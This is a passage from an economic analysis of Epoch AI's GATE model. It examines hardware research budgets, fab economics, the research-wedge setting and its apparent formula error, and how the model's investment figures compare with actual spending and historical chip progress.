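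Chips can be used almost immediately but wear out at 30 percent a year. A fab would last far longer if it lost value at 6.5 percent a year, like ordinary capital in GATE, but it would earn nothing during construction. A fab that costs $10 billion at the start and takes two years to build would have to earn about $1.3 billion in its first year of production to be worthwhile at a 5 percent discount rate, and about $8 billion at a 34 percent rate. At the higher rate, Exyte's construction times would make the figure about $7 billion in Taiwan and $12 billion in the United States (own calculations). Fast economic growth therefore discourages fabs for the same reason that it discourages hardware research.

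Fabs and hardware research also make each other more valuable, because a fab can produce better chips for years as designs improve. Hardware research improves only new chips in GATE, but in a model with fabs it would also raise the output of existing fabs, until new processes need new equipment.

The planner can get 1 percent more computing power from each year's chip production by making chips 1 percent better or by making 1 percent more of them. With GATE's λ of 0.14, making them 1 percent better takes about $29 billion of extra research in one year. If the industry's capacity grows by 10 percent a year, capital spending of $130 billion implies fabs worth about $790 billion, so 1 percent more capacity costs about $8 billion. But the extra wafers also need materials, power and staff, which cost up to $3.5 billion a year on Davidson's figures, while a better design adds no such cost. At $3.5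 billion a year, research becomes the cheaper option after about six years (own rough calculations, ignoring discounting, wear and the construction delay). If λ were higher, this would happen sooner.

The answer would also depend on whether fabs are short of capacity. During a shortage, a better design is the only way to get more compute before new fabs open, so research is worth more than GATE implies. In a glut, the planner has already paid for the fabs, so if nobody needs the extra compute, better chips leave some fabs idle and save only running costs. On Davidson's figures, those are at most 64 percent of the chip bill, so a 1 percent improvement would save at most 0.64 percent of the bill (own calculation).

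## What private investors would choose instead

GATE's planner counts the benefits of a better chip to everyone. Companies fund most real hardware research, and they count only the benefits they can turn into profit. The owner of a chip or fab can sell its output, but knowledge from research is harder to keep private. So private investors may spend too little on hardware research compared with fabs and chips, even if they agree with the planner about what AI will be worth.

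### Who gains from a better chip

Suppose the world spends $200 billion a year on AI chips and Nvidia finds a way to make them 1 percent better. The planner counts a saving of $2 billion a year. If Nvidia sells half of the chips and raises its prices by half a percent, it collects $500 million of that, and its customers keep another $500 million. Nvidia earns nothing from the remaining $1 billion, which appears once other chipmakers adopt the improvement. They can learn about it from papers, from engineers who change jobs and from the finished chip.

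Nvidia also loses its share of the gain when rivals catch up. With a 5 percent discount rate and flat chip spending, a company that kept the entire gain for two years and then lost it would capture only 17 percent of the value that the planner counts. Keeping the gain for five years would raise this to 38 percent. With a 34 percent discount rate, the company would capture 54 percent in two years (own calculations). A boom therefore narrows the gap between private and social returns, because the planner also gives little weight to distant savings.

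Market power lets a company keep more of the gain from its research. If Nvidia had no serious rivals, it could double a chip's speed and charge nearly twice the price. It would then have almost as much reason as the planner to pay for the research, but H would hardly rise, because the higher price would offset most of the added speed. Large buyers can avoid this by designing their own chips, as Google does with its TPU processors. Google keeps the whole gain on every chip it uses, so it can justify more research as its chip budget grows.

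Racing can even lead companies to spend more than the planner would. In his review for Epoch AI, Golub notes that companies in winner-take-all markets may overinvest in the short run to secure a stronger claim on monopoly profits. He compares this to a research subsidy. Part of the winner's profit comes from sales its rivals lose, which the planner would not count as a benefit.

Golub adds that a market with good enough intellectual property rights could in principle pay researchers for everything they contribute. He also doubts it is obvious that companies do too little AI research, since they ignore the harm that AI might do to others, such as making biological hazards harder to control. That objection is about whether faster AI progress is good at all, and GATE's planner cannot account for it.

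Actual research budgets give a rough idea of how much of the gain from hardware research the chip industry keeps. With a 5 percent discount rate and flat chip spending, the best hardware research budget is about 41 cents per dollar of chips, or $223 billion for an industry with $550 billion in revenue. The industry actually spends $70 billion to $100 billion, which would make sense for investors who kept between a third and a half of the gain (own calculation). The implied share is smaller if investors expect chip sales to grow and larger if they require much higher returns.

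### The research wedge

GATE has an optional setting, the research wedge (ξ), for the difference between private and social returns. It makes the planner understate what research achieves. The default is 8, and users can choose any value from 2 to 20. The planner divides research spending by ξ before working out what it will achieve:

growth rate of H that the planner expects = θ × H^(−φ) × (research spending ÷ ξ)^λ

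The same wedge applies to software research. This assumption is convenient but doubtful, because a rival can copy a published training method much faster than it can copy TSMC's manufacturing process.

When the planner counts only an eighth of the research money, it cuts research by about 29 percent. The cut is this small because λ is only 0.14, so the planner expects an eighth of the money to produce about 75 percent of the growth. A company that kept an eighth of the gain would cut research far more, because research would work as well as before but each improvement would be worth only an eighth as much to the company. Its best budget would be about eleven times smaller.

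The table gives both results for several wedges, as a percentage of what each would be without a wedge (own calculations, holding the total value of a better chip fixed).

| Wedge (ξ) | Growth the planner expects from an unchanged budget | Research budget the planner chooses | Research budget of a company that keeps 1/ξ of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 91% | 89% | 45% |
| 8 | 75% | 71% | 9% |
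| 10 | 72% | 69% | 7% |
| 20 | 66% | 61% | 3% |

The third column equals ξ^(−λ/(1−λ)) and the fourth equals ξ^(−1/(1−λ)). If λ were 0.5, a wedge of 8 would cut the planner's research to an eighth, which is probably what most users expect the setting to do. Epoch AI's documentation states that a wedge of 5 cuts research investment "by 1/5th". With λ at 0.14 the cut is 23 percent, so the documentation is almost right, though perhaps by accident.

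Epoch AI could represent a company that keeps an eighth of the gain by dividing the expected growth rate by ξ instead of dividing the money. This small change to the model would give the wedge the effect shown in the table's last column.

### A missing factor

The published formula for the wedge seems to contain a mistake. Epoch AI writes the effect of one more research dollar on the growth rate of H as:

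θ × λ × H^(−φ) × (research spending ÷ ξ)^(λ−1)

Differentiating the planner's research equation gives the same expression multiplied by 1/ξ, because only 1/ξ of each extra dollar counts. Without that factor, a wedge of 8 makes an extra research dollar look about six times more effective, and the planner would spend eight times as much on research instead of 29 percent less (own calculations). The formula for software research also omits this factor.

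The mistake is probably only in the written formula. Epoch AI describes the wedge as lowering research investment, and Potlogea and Ho found that a wedge of 10 barely changed total AI investment in 2025. If their calculations had used the printed formula, they would probably have noticed a tenfold increase in research.

### A plan that nobody revises

With the wedge switched on, the computer solves the model in two steps. It first finds the best plan for a planner who believes the wrong research equation. It then runs the economy forward with the correct equation while holding the planner's choices fixed, such as the share of output that goes to each kind of investment.

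The planner therefore never notices the mistake. If the research budget is 71 percent of its former size, the planner expects H to grow by about 19.6 percent a year, but it grows by 26.2 percent. After ten years, chips would be almost twice as good as the plan assumed, ignoring fishing out and the physical ceiling (own calculations). A real company would see within a year or two that its chips were better than forecast and revise its budget. Epoch AI considered solving the problem again every year, but this would have taken much more computing.

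According to Epoch AI's documentation, however, the wedge also lowers the social returns to research, which makes it "quite conservative". That would be true if the wrong equation also determined the simulated outcomes, but in the two-step method the correct equation determines them. It is unclear which description fits the online version.

If the wedge really weakened research, H would grow by 19.6 percent a year. A company keeping an eighth of the gain would produce the same growth, and so the same chips, with an eighth of the planner's budget (own calculations). This version of the wedge would be a reasonable way to simulate slow progress but a poor guide to spending.

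A low λ also makes the underfunding of hardware research less worrying. Even if companies cut research elevenfold, H would double every three and a half years instead of every two and a half (own calculation). If λ is higher than 0.14, underfunding slows the growth of H more.

### Why the wedge barely moves the total

The wedge applies only to research, so its effect on total AI investment depends on research's share of that total, which Potlogea and Ho don't report. The table shows how a wedge of 10 would change the first-year total of 24 percent of GWP for three possible research shares (own calculations, holding chip spending fixed).

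| Research as a share of first-year AI investment | Total with GATE's wedge | Total if investors kept a tenth of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 23% of GWP | 22% of GWP |
| 25% | 22% of GWP | 18% of GWP |
| 50% | 20% of GWP | 13% of GWP |

Research probably made up a quarter of the total or less, since a fall from 24 to 20 percent would be a noticeable change. The rule for the best split also gives about a quarter of all AI investment, or 34 cents of hardware and software research per dollar of chips, at a 34 percent discount rate with flat chip spending. But the rule works badly when chip spending jumps, so this agreement is only weak evidence.

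GATE's wedge is therefore too weak to show how much private investors would hold back on research. A stronger wedge would have a larger effect, but the planner would still invest at least a tenth of world output because nothing in this setting makes chips less attractive.

### Investors who doubt that AI can do everything

Doubt about how far AI can automate work lowers investment much more. In GATE's uncertainty setting, the planner considers several possible limits on the share of tasks AI can ever do, each with a probability. When AI passes a limit, the planner rules it out and plans with the rest.

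Epoch AI gives an example in which investors see a 50 percent chance that AI can do at most half of all tasks, a 30 percent chance that the limit is 80 percent, and a 20 percent chance that there is no limit. Once AI passes the halfway mark, the first possibility is ruled out. The example splits its 50 points evenly between the other two, which gives a 55 percent chance of the 80 percent limit and a 45 percent chance of no limit. The model's own updating formula instead scales up the remaining probabilities in proportion, which gives 60 and 40 percent (own calculation). The difference is small, but a rational investor would not split the points evenly.

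Potlogea and Ho combined a wedge of 10 with a 50 percent chance that AI would never do more than 30 percent of tasks. This lowered first-year AI investment in their model from 24 percent of gross world product to about 15 percent, or roughly $16 trillion. Almost all of the drop must come from the chance of limited automation.

In GATE, investors who see a 50 percent chance of disappointment would still spend this much because even the disappointing outcome is very valuable. If AI could do 30 percent of tasks in unlimited amounts instead of 10 percent, output would be about 50 percent higher, even without extra capital (own calculation from the default settings). That gain is worth more than $50 trillion a year. The case for spending trillions would fail only if investors doubted that AI could do even 30 percent of tasks.

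The setting leaves out some doubts that real investors probably have. The planner still knows how much training each task requires, although Epoch AI's own range for full automation runs from 10^33 to 10^41 FLOP. An investor who thinks full automation might need ten thousand times more compute than expected has a good reason to wait. The simulated economy also follows the most optimistic path the planner considers possible, so doubts about the limits of automation always turn out to be wrong.

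GATE's third optional setting assumes that people cannot change jobs when AI takes over their tasks. With all three settings on, the world economy still grows by 12 percent a year when AI can do 40 percent of tasks. Potlogea and Ho left all three out of the default simulation because they did not want to force the model to produce a particular result.

### Actual spending

Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta spent about $410 billion on capital projects in 2025 and planned about $725 billion for 2026. These figures measure AI investment only roughly, because they include warehouses and ordinary data centers and leave out other companies and countries. GATE's $25 trillion for 2025 is about 60 times what the four companies spent that year, and the $16 trillion in the more cautious simulation is almost 40 times as much (own calculations).

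The gap is shrinking, though. In March 2025, *GATE* described compute investment of more than 10 percent of world output as about a 50-fold increase. The same investment would be about a 15-fold increase over the four companies' plans for 2026 (own calculation). If their spending kept growing by 77 percent a year, it would pass $25 trillion around 2033. That is very unlikely, but the growth so far suggests that investors in 2025 underestimated how much they would soon want to spend.

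Investor error cannot plausibly explain the whole gap. The planner buys chips until the last one is worth only what it costs. If all $25 trillion went on compute, adjustment costs would raise the cost of the last H100 to at least $5 million, using Epoch AI's higher estimate of the existing compute stock. Real companies could buy the same chip for about $40,000. If GATE's valuation were correct, a company that kept 1 percent of the chip's value would have made a profit (own calculations). Some companies might overlook this opportunity, but probably not all.

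Companies capturing too little of AI's value probably doesn't explain the gap, because by the same calculation they would have to keep less than 1 percent of what a chip earns. They also would not have needed to wait for others to invest. In GATE, AI begins to take over new tasks once the largest training run is a little over 200 times larger than at the start of 2025, if the system can also use a lot of compute for each task. About $12 billion of chips running at full speed for a year could do that much training (own calculation). Even if the real cost were several times higher, large technology companies could have afforded it in 2025.

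Potlogea and Ho suggest some explanations that GATE doesn't include, such as heavy taxes on unusually high AI profits, a dislike of risks with unknown probabilities, and a tendency to assume that the future will look like the present. Some of these are probably real. But given the price of $5 million per chip, the model itself seems to cause much of the gap, through its steep adjustment costs and its assumptions about how soon AI becomes valuable.

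The gap is much smaller in compute than in dollars. With GATE's adjustment costs, $25 trillion buys only three to five times as much compute as $410 billion (own calculation, assuming both sums are spent entirely on compute).

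## Are the modeled hardware research budgets realistic?

Part of the planner's $25 trillion pays for hardware research. Company accounts show roughly what the world spends on this research today, and the history of other research programs shows how fast such spending can grow. The record of chip improvement is less conclusive evidence of how much progress the spending produces.

### The starting budget

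Epoch AI extrapolated its figure of $100 billion a year mainly from Intel's research budget. Intel spent $17.5 billion on research in 2022, far more than TSMC ($5.5 billion), Nvidia ($5.3 billion), AMD ($5 billion) or ASML ($3.4 billion). Because the budgets looked so unequal, Epoch AI assumed that they follow Zipf's law, in which the second-largest budget is half the largest, the third-largest is a third of the largest, and so on. For 100 companies this adds up to about $90 billion, which Epoch AI rounded up.

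The pattern fits the known budgets fairly well. It gives $40 billion for the top five companies, and the five that Epoch AI looked up spent $36.7 billion (own calculations). Those may not be the top five, since Samsung, Qualcomm and Broadcom also do a lot of chip research. More than half of the estimate, about $51 billion, is for 95 companies whose budgets Epoch AI did not check. The assumed number of companies matters little, though, since halving it to 50 would give $79 billion and doubling it to 200 would give $103 billion. The figures are also old, but even if Nvidia has tripled its research budget since 2022, that would add only $11 billion (own calculations).

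Davidson instead started from an industry total of $80 billion for semiconductor research in 2022. At his growth rate of 5 percent a year, this would reach about $93 billion in 2025 (own calculation), so the two methods agree to within 10 percent.

However, they agree on the research budget of the whole chip industry, whereas H in GATE describes AI chips such as the H100. Much of Intel's research, for example, went into processors for laptops and servers. Davidson guessed that "maybe a few billion" dollars went into AI chip research. He based this on Nvidia, which spent about $4 billion on research in 2021 and had about 80 percent of the AI chip market, but he did not know how much of that money went into AI. Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, the three companies most directly behind the H100, spent $14.2 billion on research in 2022 (own calculation), and some of that paid for better phone and gaming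 chips. The relevant budget for H could therefore be anywhere from a few billion dollars to $100 billion.

This uncertainty affects the planner less than one might expect. Epoch AI sets the scaling constant so that the starting budget, whatever it is, produces growth of 27.5 percent a year. If the true starting budget were $14 billion, spending $100 billion would raise growth to about 36 percent. The planner's best ratio of research spending to chip spending would rise by roughly a quarter (own calculations). A lower starting figure mainly makes the planner's budget a larger increase over today's.

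### Trillions of dollars a year

At a 34 percent discount rate, the rule for the best split gives 10 to 45 cents of hardware research per dollar of chips, depending on how fast chip spending grows, and 24 to 30 cents of software research. At those ratios, hardware research would take $1.9 trillion to $6.4 trillion of the planner's $25 trillion (own calculations).

The lower end is more likely. When Potlogea and Ho made the planner undervalue research, total investment barely changed, which suggests that both kinds of research together received a quarter of the money or less. More research also makes H grow faster, which makes further research more valuable. Correcting for this raises the lower figure from $1.9 trillion to about $2.7 trillion (own calculation). This estimate is rough because the rule works badly when chip spending jumps. The planner's budget is probably about $3 trillion a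 year, or about thirty times the starting budget.

Davidson estimated that the world spends about $2 trillion a year on research of every kind. His ceiling for hardware research is $2.5 trillion, and he expected the budget to reach it after about 20 years of rapid growth. GATE's planner would pass that ceiling in the first year.

With λ at 0.14, spending thirty times as much on hardware research, an extra $2.9 trillion, raises H's growth from 27.5 to 44 percent a year, so H doubles every 19 months instead of every 30. After one year, chips would be about 18 percent better than they would have been otherwise. The research budget looks sensible only because the planner spends $18 trillion a year on chips, so this improvement saves about $2.8 trillion every year (own calculations).

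### Who would do the research?

If 70 percent of the money pays for people, as in Davidson's formula, and each researcher costs $200,000 a year, the starting budget would pay for 350,000 researchers and $3 trillion would pay for 10.5 million. At the same cost per person, the world's entire research budget would pay for about 7 million (own calculations). The planner would need 1.5 times as many researchers as work in all fields today, and nearly all of them would need to know about chips.

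GATE's settings imply a much smaller workforce. Epoch AI gets λ by multiplying 0.4, the returns to researchers' work, by 0.35, the exponent that relates the research budget to the amount of work it buys. With that exponent, doubling the budget buys only about 27 percent more work. Thirty times the money buys about 3.3 times as much work, so the planner would employ some 1.2 million people at about $1.8 million each (own calculations). Finding that many chip researchers is difficult but conceivable, at least over a decade.

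But if most of the extra money only raises researchers' pay, it is not a real cost to the planner. Like Nvidia's profit, higher pay transfers money to people who can spend it. GATE instead subtracts the whole research budget from what people could consume or invest. A planner who counted only the researchers' work as a cost would use a λ of 0.4. The best ratio of research to chips would then almost triple, and the planner would want far more researchers than the world has, so the number of researchers would limit the budget, as Davidson assumes.

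A budget of this size would also draw scientists away from medicine, energy and other fields. GATE leaves out this loss because it models no technological progress outside AI hardware and software. Its output depends on workers, machines and AI, so output would not fall if a cancer laboratory closed because its physicists had moved to lithography. Epoch AI lists the missing progress as a limitation, mainly because AI might speed up other research. That would mean GATE understates the benefits of AI, but the omission also makes large hardware budgets look better than they are.

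### How fast research budgets have grown

Research budgets have rarely grown nearly this fast. Federal research spending in the United States grew by about 11 percent a year from 1937 to 1953, though Davidson calls that number sketchy, and American civilian research spending grew by 17 percent a year from 1950 to 1966. The fastest case in his *Takeoff speeds report* is American space research, which grew by 36 percent a year for twelve years. At that rate, hardware research would take more than nine years to grow thirtyfold (own calculation).

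The only precedent for a jump within a year is the Covid-19 pandemic. Between January and June 2020, the number of papers on the disease grew almost a hundredfold. Davidson took this as evidence that scientists can change fields faster than he had thought, but he doubted that the newcomers contributed nearly as much as the existing experts. Covid-19 research also started from almost nothing, and a biologist studying a new virus can often use the laboratory she already has, whereas a physicist who moves to chip manufacturing needs machines that only a few companies own.

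The table compares the planner's budget with slower paths over five years. The figures use GATE's equation with λ = 0.14 and ignore fishing out and the physical ceiling (own calculations).

| Hardware research budget | Budget after five years | Total spent over five years | H after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at $100 billion | $100 billion | $0.5 trillion | 4.0 times the start |
| Grows by 17% a year, as in Davidson's model | $234 billion | $0.8 trillion | 4.3 times |
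| Grows by 36% a year, like space research | $605 billion | $1.4 trillion | 4.8 times |
| Jumps to $3 trillion at once | $3 trillion | $15 trillion | 9.1 times |

Even a research program that grew as fast as the space race would make chips only about a fifth better after five years than they would be with no program. The planner's budget would make them more than twice as good, but would cost about ten times as much as the space-race path. An unrealistic budget therefore distorts chip quality in GATE, but far less than it distorts research spending. If λ were 0.4, the distortion of chip quality would be severe, because thirty times the money would make H grow by about 107 percent a year (own calculation).

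### What Davidson's 5.2 measures

These results depend on λ and φ. Epoch AI's value for φ relies on Davidson's estimate that FLOP per dollar doubles 5.2 times for each doubling of cumulative research spending. He calculated the same ratio for several periods. The growth rates are continuously compounded.

| Period | Ratio | Growth of FLOP per dollar | Growth of cumulative research spending |
|---|---|---|---|
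| 1970–2018 | 6.7 | 53% a year | 7.9% a year |
| 1970–2008 | 7.1 | 61% | 8.5% |
| 2008–2018 | 4.3 | 23% | 5.4% |
| 2006–2022, graphics processors only | 5.2 | 28% | 5.4% |

The spending figures cover semiconductor research and are adjusted for inflation. Davidson extended them beyond 2015 by assuming that recent growth continued. He read FLOP per dollar for the first three rows off a chart in an earlier report. The last row uses Epoch AI's data on graphics processors.

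The ratio attributes every gain in FLOP per dollar to semiconductor research and none to other causes, such as larger production runs. It also depends heavily on which research is counted. Nvidia's research budget grew by 14 percent a year from 2005 to 2021, while FLOP per dollar on graphics processors grew by 28 percent a year over nearly the same period, which would give a ratio of 2.0 (own calculation). Counting only Nvidia is clearly wrong, since TSMC and ASML made much of the progress possible. But including research on every kind of chip may make AI hardware look easier to improve than it is, because companies were shifting effort towards graphics processors during those years.

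Modelers also cannot use the ratio to predict the effect of a sudden surge in research spending, because spending grew smoothly throughout the period. Davidson's report notes that if λ is below 1, the ratio applies to a running total in which each year's spending is first raised to the power λ. Modelers cannot estimate λ from smooth spending data, so they have to use other evidence.

### Moore's law and the growing research effort

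*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), the best-known study of chip research, seems at first to contradict such high returns. Under Moore's law, the number of transistors that fit on a chip doubles regularly. The study found that each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The Register's article on an earlier version of the study, *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017), reports that research productivity in semiconductors was falling by about 6.8 percent a year.

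Research productivity here means the growth rate per researcher. It can fall a long way even when research has high returns, because chips have improved so much. At 6.8 percent a year, an eighteenfold fall takes about 42 years. If density doubled every two years in that time, it doubled 21 times, while the number of researchers doubled just over four times. Density therefore doubled about five times for each doubling of researchers (own calculation).

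This is very close to Davidson's 5.2, but he took his spending data from the same study, so it is not independent confirmation. The two estimates also measure slightly different things, since a denser chip is not necessarily cheaper. The study still supports a ratio of about five for the number of researchers, which is how Epoch AI used it to calculate φ.

GATE's λ/φ is only 1.8 because Epoch AI lowered λ to 0.14 to measure research in money but kept the same φ. At that ratio, with research spending growing by 5.4 percent a year, H would eventually grow by about 10 percent a year (own calculation), while Davidson measured 28 percent. A consistent calculation would use a φ of 0.027, since Davidson's ratio is already in dollars and includes any pay rises.

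Epoch AI's choice of a lower λ has some merit, even if it was unintentional. A sudden increase in funding mostly raises pay, because the number of chip researchers can't grow quickly. Over several decades, universities train more people, so extra funding increases research more reliably. The lower λ describes the first few years after a jump in spending and the ratio of 5.2 describes the long run, but GATE uses the lower λ for all 160 years.

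### Running the equation over the past

One way to choose between 1.8 and 5.2 is to apply GATE's equation to past decades. The calculation for the next table starts in 1970 and sets the scaling constant so that H grows until 2008 at the average rate Davidson measured, 61 percent a year. After that, it assumes that research spending grows by 5 percent a year and uses the default physical ceiling. The last column instead uses Davidson's rule and assumes that returns stayed at their pre-2008 level. All predictions are this report's own calculations.

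| Period | Measured growth of FLOP per dollar | GATE's defaults (λ/φ = 1.8) | GATE with φ = 0.027 (λ/φ = 5.2) | Davidson's rule with a ratio of 7.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–2018 | 23% a year | 22% | 32% | 38% |
| 2006–2022, graphics processors | 28% | 21% | 31% | 38% |

GATE's defaults match the first period almost exactly, which is surprising because its value of φ comes from mixing two measures. The ratio of 5.2 works better for graphics processors, which are more relevant to AI. Two overlapping periods are too few to settle the question, but they suggest that returns have fallen since 2008 and that GATE's assumption that progress gets harder as chips improve is right.

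The test provides almost no information about λ on its own. Raising λ to 0.4 while keeping φ at 0.0769 predicts about 31 percent for the first period, nearly the same as the other calculation with a ratio of 5.2. Yet these two settings give growth of 107 and 44 percent a year if the budget jumps thirtyfold. Whether the planner's budget is worthwhile therefore depends on λ, which past chip data cannot determine.

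### What newer chips show

GATE's starting growth rate of 27.5 percent fits recent data well. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) finds that the speed of Nvidia's data center processors has doubled every 1.43 years for calculations with 16-bit numbers, a short format that AI can often use, and every 1.67 years for 32-bit numbers. Release prices have doubled about every five years. Computation per dollar therefore doubled every 2.0 years for 16-bit numbers, or 35 percent a year, and every 2.5 years for 32-bit numbers, or 28 percent a year (own calculations).

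The chips' memory size and bandwidth (the speed at which a chip can move data in and out of memory) improved much more slowly, doubling every 3.3 to 3.4 years. Per dollar, they improved by about 7 percent a year (own calculation). Large AI systems move huge amounts of data, so counting FLOP probably overstates how much more useful each dollar of chips has become. If memory limits a system, spending on better processor designs may achieve much less than GATE's equation predicts.

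Some of the past gains also can't happen again. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) cites a finding that FLOP per dollar on the graphics processors used in AI doubled about every two years, and that specialization, including shorter number formats, contributed up to another factor of ten. Designers can move from 32-bit to 16-bit and then 8-bit numbers, but they will soon be unable to shorten them further. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023) notes that between Nvidia's A100 and H100, about three years apart, transistor density rose by only 50 percent and the price per transistor went up.

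Progress in manufacturing therefore seems to have slowed, while better designs have kept FLOP per dollar growing. This favors a planner who can pay for research on AI chips specifically, at least for a while. It also makes growth of 44 percent a year for decades harder to believe, since that would require manufacturing to improve quickly again or a new way of computing to replace today's chips.

### Unrealistic, or a sign that investors spend too little?

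Potlogea and Ho allow for both possibilities when they discuss AI investment as a whole. The hardware research budget is not believable as a forecast. Nobody could hire enough chip researchers in one year to use $3 trillion well, and no company would try. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026. Even if all of it went on chips, the extra $2.9 trillion of research would save them only about $110 billion a year (own calculation), so they would be better off buying more chips.

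Applying the rule for the best split to actual budgets gives a more useful estimate of underspending. With $725 billion of chips, the best hardware research budget under the rule is about $250 billion a year if the economy grows at its usual pace, and about $73 billion if the economy grows by 20 percent a year while chip spending stays flat. It is about $330 billion if chip spending keeps growing by 30 percent a year at the higher discount rate (own calculations). The whole chip industry spends about $100 billion, so investors might be spending anywhere from a third of the best amount to somewhat more than they should.

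Research on AI chips alone looks more underfunded. If Nvidia, TSMC and ASML have doubled their research spending since 2022, to about $28 billion a year, the rule would recommend between two and a half and twelve times as much (own calculation). But those companies also benefit from work by suppliers, universities and other chipmakers that doesn't appear in their accounts. The $725 billion in capital spending also includes buildings and power equipment, so spending on chips is lower. A severalfold shortfall is plausible, but even the highest estimate is well below the thirtyfold increase in GATE.

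The two possibilities would be easier to tell apart in GATE if expanding research quickly cost extra, as expanding the compute stock does. At present, for a given starting level of H, a research budget produces the same growth in H whether the planner raised it thirtyfold in one year or over 20 years. Epoch AI could use a λ of around 0.4 for the long run and add an adjustment cost for hiring and training people. The planner would then probably spend much less on research at first than under GATE's defaults, and eventually more.
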